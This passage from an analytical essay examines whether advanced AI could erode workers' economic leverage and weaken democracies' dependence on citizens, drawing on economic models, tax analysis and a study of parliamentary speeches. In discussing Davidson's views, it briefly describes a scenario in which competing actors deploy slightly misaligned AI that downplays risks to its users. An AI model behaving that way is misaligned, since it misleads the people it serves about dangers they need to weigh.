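More studies of policy skewed toward the affluent don't help much. The findings from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden aren't independent evidence, because a general tendency of democracies to favor the affluent would produce all five. If they were independent, the estimate would rise from 20 to 31 percent. The northern European findings may count slightly against the theory, since the labor share there probably fell little.

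This evidence concerns whether decoupling has already begun. Someone who expects AI to cause decoupling in the 2030s and someone who expects it never to happen should expect the same data today. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the past record barely changes the forecast, which has to rest on theories of how AI would affect work and governments.

### Models of work under advanced AI

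*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages and output as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet takes little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. As in the earlier task model, machines can do the tasks that need the least computation, and the cutoff rises every year.

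In this model, doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines take over the easy tasks, the tasks left to humans become bottlenecks, which keeps pay high. But once too few of those tasks remain to occupy everyone, some workers must compete directly with machines, and the wage drops to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

The table applies the paper's formulas and parameter values to a fixed stock of machines. Output and wages start at 100.

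| Tasks machines can do | Labor share | Output | Average wage | Output lost in a general strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 66% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 67% | 53% | 113 | 91 | 100% |
| 82% | 18% | 131 | 36 | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 131 | 36 | 18% |

A fall in the labor share from 66 to 53 percent comes with somewhat lower wages and no sign of the collapse that follows. The last column shows a bigger problem with using the labor share as a warning sign. Between 82 and 100 percent, the labor share and the wage stay the same, but a general strike goes from stopping the economy to reducing output by 18 percent. Workers could therefore lose most of this kind of leverage without any change in the labor share.

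Owners would also build more machines as automation made them profitable, which would raise wages by making human work scarce again. If machines can never do some tasks, the long-run result depends on how fast they take over the tasks people still do.

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wages | Output | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Grow 2% a year | Grows 2% a year | About 40 to 57%, depending on how much households save |
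| 12% | Grow 12% a year | Grows 18% a year | Approaches zero |
| 25% | Stagnate at a low level | Grows 18% a year | Approaches zero |

Korinek and Suh write that the labor share approaches 100 percent in cases like the 12 percent one. That looks like a slip, because wages grow more slowly than output in their own formulas. The growth rates are far above anything in the historical record, so only the pattern is informative. In the 1 percent case, the labor share could fall as much as it has in the United States and then level off, with wages rising forever. In the 12 percent case, the labor share vanishes and wages rise even faster.

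*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes AGI scenarios in which AI eventually takes over every human task. If that takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the end of that period to about a third of their starting level, while the economy goes on to grow 18 percent a year. The paper describes the labor share in this scenario as declining dramatically. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but takes much longer to automate the harder ones. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around the ninth year, when owners have built enough machines to make labor for the remaining tasks scarce.

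Korinek and Suh took their 5- and 20-year timelines from a May 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so their results are scenarios, not forecasts. The results also change with the assumptions. If production needs a fixed resource such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep rising after machines become able to do everything.

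*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long run of an economy in which AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and compute grows without limit. Pascual Restrepo developed the task model with Acemoglu and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality may not be. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

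This puts a ceiling on the labor share:

labor share ≤ H ÷ (H + Q)

If replicating everyone's work would take 100 units of compute, and the economy's compute grows from 100 units to 900 and then to 9,900, the ceiling on labor's share of income drops from 50 percent to 10 percent and then to 1 percent, even if nobody's pay falls.

The theorem does not predict when labor's share will fall. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all existing computers and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. The total for 8 billion brains, H, is therefore roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. Compute would have to grow between ten thousand and ten million times before the ceiling on labor's share fell to 50 percent. It grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s, and at that pace the required growth would take roughly 20 to 40 years. The actual share could fall much sooner, because software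 may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to, so an efficient economy can't pay them less. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, its workers would have to outbid AI companies for them.

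The theorem is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two compare the future with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, whereas machines already do 61 percent of tasks at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations. After the collapse, workers in their model earn exactly what they would have earned without any machines. Restrepo's guarantee therefore allows a large fall from today's wages.

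Both models imply that the labor share shrinks toward zero once machines can do everything and compute or capital keeps growing. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that after AGI hardly anyone would notice. Good wages wouldn't restore the leverage workers now have from being able to stop work.

### Taxes when few people earn wages

Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports, without giving a source, that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States and 46 percent in Britain in 2024. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, points out that most OECD countries also tax labor more heavily than capital. AI could therefore raise output without raising revenue to match.

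The loss of revenue may be easier to repair than the loss of governments' dependence on workers. At the earlier example's tax rates of 30 percent on wages and 20 percent on capital income, a fall in the labor share from 53 to 5 percent lowers revenue from 25.3 to 20.5 percent of national income. Economic growth of about a quarter would make up the difference, but the share of revenue from wages would fall from 63 to 7 percent.

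Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect taxation to change in two stages. As AI displaces workers, governments could rely mainly on consumption taxes. They would have more reason to tax some goods at higher rates than others, because they would worry less about discouraging work. Later, autonomous AI systems might produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems.

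Korinek and Lockwood compare that tax to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish. Suppose the stock of AI systems is worth 100 and grows 18 percent a year. If a government takes 18 percent each year, it collects 18 every year and the stock stays at 100. If it takes 8 percent, it collects only 8 at first, but the stock grows 10 percent a year, and after about nine years the lower rate brings in more money each year. The best rate depends on how patient the public is.

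A consumption tax might make the state look more dependent on its citizens than it is. If the government pays people 100 in benefits and taxes their spending at 20 percent, it gets back 20. These people would count as taxpayers, but a ruler who stopped paying them would save 80.

### Four views of where this leads

Kulveit and colleagues expect implicit alignment to fail as AI replaces people, and explicit alignment to weaken with it. The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that a future in which engineers solve AI alignment but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people don't share. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn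 wages, competition between easily copied AIs would probably keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than half. He also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control, since they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and would be few enough to agree on a response.

Davidson's argument is fairly convincing about those few dozen people, but much less so about everyone else. He says that only a small fraction of humans would own the capital, and he accepts that states may lose their reason to serve citizens whose labor has no value. He finds the theory much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few kept it, without anyone staging a coup. On whether institutions would still answer to ordinary citizens, he is close to agreeing with Kulveit and colleagues.

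Davidson also thinks society can wait, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. This is a good reason not to design every remedy now. But waiting works only if the people losing influence still have enough of it to get a remedy adopted. If the gains go to a small group, that group will have less reason to change course than Davidson expects people to have if everyone loses.

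When he tried to state the strongest version of the opposing case, it persuaded him more than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and people gain an advantage over each other by using AI that doesn't quite serve their interests. They come to accept this as normal and prefer AI that plays down the risks. He still doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because people would put millions of AI systems to work on the problem.

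Boix expects strain on advanced democracies but thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely. His evidence that rich democracies survive comes only from countries that needed most of their workers, so it doesn't cover countries where AI has removed that need.

Daron Acemoglu thinks the outcome depends on which technology people choose to build. His book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (August 2026) argues, according to IWB Blog, for "pro-worker AI", which makes people more productive instead of replacing them. For example, AI could help electricians find faults in complicated grids, or help teachers by assessing students' answers and suggesting how to group them. Acemoglu thinks market incentives create a small or moderate bias toward automation, which policy could correct. Part of that bias may come from taxes. Dorrell reports Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add about 25 percent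 to the cost of labor but only 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment.

Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about whether people would keep doing new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. If so, a machine that can do every elementary task can do every new job, and pro-worker AI would help workers only until such a machine exists, unless society chose to keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh also calculate that slowing automation could benefit workers a great deal, but that the economy would lose a growing fraction of its output.

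### Whether votes would be enough

Workers who lost their economic leverage could still vote, and Boix calls the protection this gives them re-equilibration. Politicians who fear losing elections respond to whatever harms the voters they need, with training, transfers or limits on the technology. This response keeps most people attached to democracy.

Boix's two conditions are that the shock is not too abrupt or too large, and that politicians remain accountable to the public and not to a few donors or industries. A 20-year transition in Korinek and Suh's model would leave time for about five national elections, but in the five-year scenario wages collapse within a single term in many countries. Boix also warns that AI companies that hire few people may stop supporting public spending on health and education, which businesses used to accept because they needed capable workers. Voters without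 good jobs would then probably demand plain redistribution.

In the earlier tax example, a median voter with no income would want a tax rate of 100 percent. Majority rule would give her a lot, but it would also give owners more reason to fight it, and in *Automation and Repression* high taxes make a coup worthwhile. Votes therefore protect people best when owners lose less by accepting the result of a vote than by resisting it.

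Retired people are the most encouraging precedent for democracies staying responsive to citizens who don't work, since they vote and receive public benefits. But they are a minority, and a working majority supports them. Most of them paid taxes for decades, and younger voters expect to need the same benefits one day. People who never had a job couldn't base a claim on decades of taxes, though they might have many more votes.

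Kuwait comes closer to being a country whose citizens have votes but little economic leverage, and its emir suspended parliament in 2024. That is discouraging, though an established democracy has no unelected ruler with the power to suspend parliament.

Workers can also use their leverage to win rules while they still have that leverage. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023, and how striking American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Such rules last only as long as somebody enforces them, and a future employer that doesn't need writers or dockworkers has little reason to renew them.

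The vote probably matters a lot, but nobody has tested its effect in isolation. Boix proposes supplementing it with a "universal basic capital." Each person would receive some capital at birth and, as an adult, could spend only the returns. Unlike a yearly benefit, this would not let each new government use the payments as leverage. Boix recommends it only if and after AI creates a permanently unemployed class.

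### Indicators

Each of these measures could separate decoupling from long-standing inequality better than another study of whom policy favors.

| Indicator | Would count for decoupling | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's part in public revenue | It falls, and governments then cut services that most poorer citizens want to keep | It falls, and policy follows poorer citizens as closely as before |
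| Policy response to displaced workers | Aid per displaced worker shrinks as their number grows, although most voters want more | Aid grows with the number of displaced workers |
| Parties' positions on AI and work | Job losses grow, but no party with a chance of governing takes up the workers' demands | Large parties move toward those demands as job losses grow |

A fall in labor's share of tax revenue shows that the state depends less on workers, but that is only half of decoupling. The fall may also be sensible policy, since Korinek and Lockwood argue in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that the main tax burden will have to shift away from labor. Researchers should therefore check what happens to public services afterward. They should also subtract benefits from the taxes that households pay, so that benefit money paid back as tax doesn't count as dependence on citizens.

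Forecasts of which occupations AI threatens differ widely, according to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, so researchers should count actual job losses. They also need to ask displaced workers what they want. In the survey for *What is Work For?*, which Google DeepMind supported, most people would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their pay. But a fifth of workers would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120 percent of their pay, and only 26 percent valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. If displaced workers wanted to keep their work, a government that sent them generous checks would be spending more without doing what they asked.

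A baseline already exists for what parties say about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, then had a language model classify the 19,411 matches. The model labeled 5,317 as concerning AI and work. It agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8 percent of 538 test cases.

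Parliaments are discussing AI and work more often, but still rarely. Speeches on AI rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the proportion of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches on AI and work therefore made up about 0.6 percent of all parliamentary speeches in early 2026.

Chueri and Törnberg also recorded what speakers wanted governments to do.

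| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Help firms and the state adopt AI, or invest in it | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Parties disagree mainly about whether AI is a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called it a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent of such speeches. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but still leaned toward adoption. Greens more often saw a threat and were evenly split between regulating AI and promoting it. Parties in government were more optimistic than those in opposition, even after controlling for ideology.

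The radical right is the most interesting case for the argument about decoupling. Earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for these parties, yet the parties talk about AI much as the mainstream right does. Those voters may lack representation on AI, which threatens their jobs. They may also have chosen the party for its stance on immigration and care little about its view of AI.

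The near absence of compensation could also reflect low demand for it. AI's measured effect on the labor share is small so far, so few people have lost enough to form a group that parties would want to compensate. The study also covers speeches rather than laws, and it doesn't compare what parties say with what their voters want. Researchers could repeat the classification every year and compare the results with layoffs and opinion polls. If compensation stayed near 2 percent while job losses mounted and most voters asked for help, that would be hard to explain by a lack of demand.
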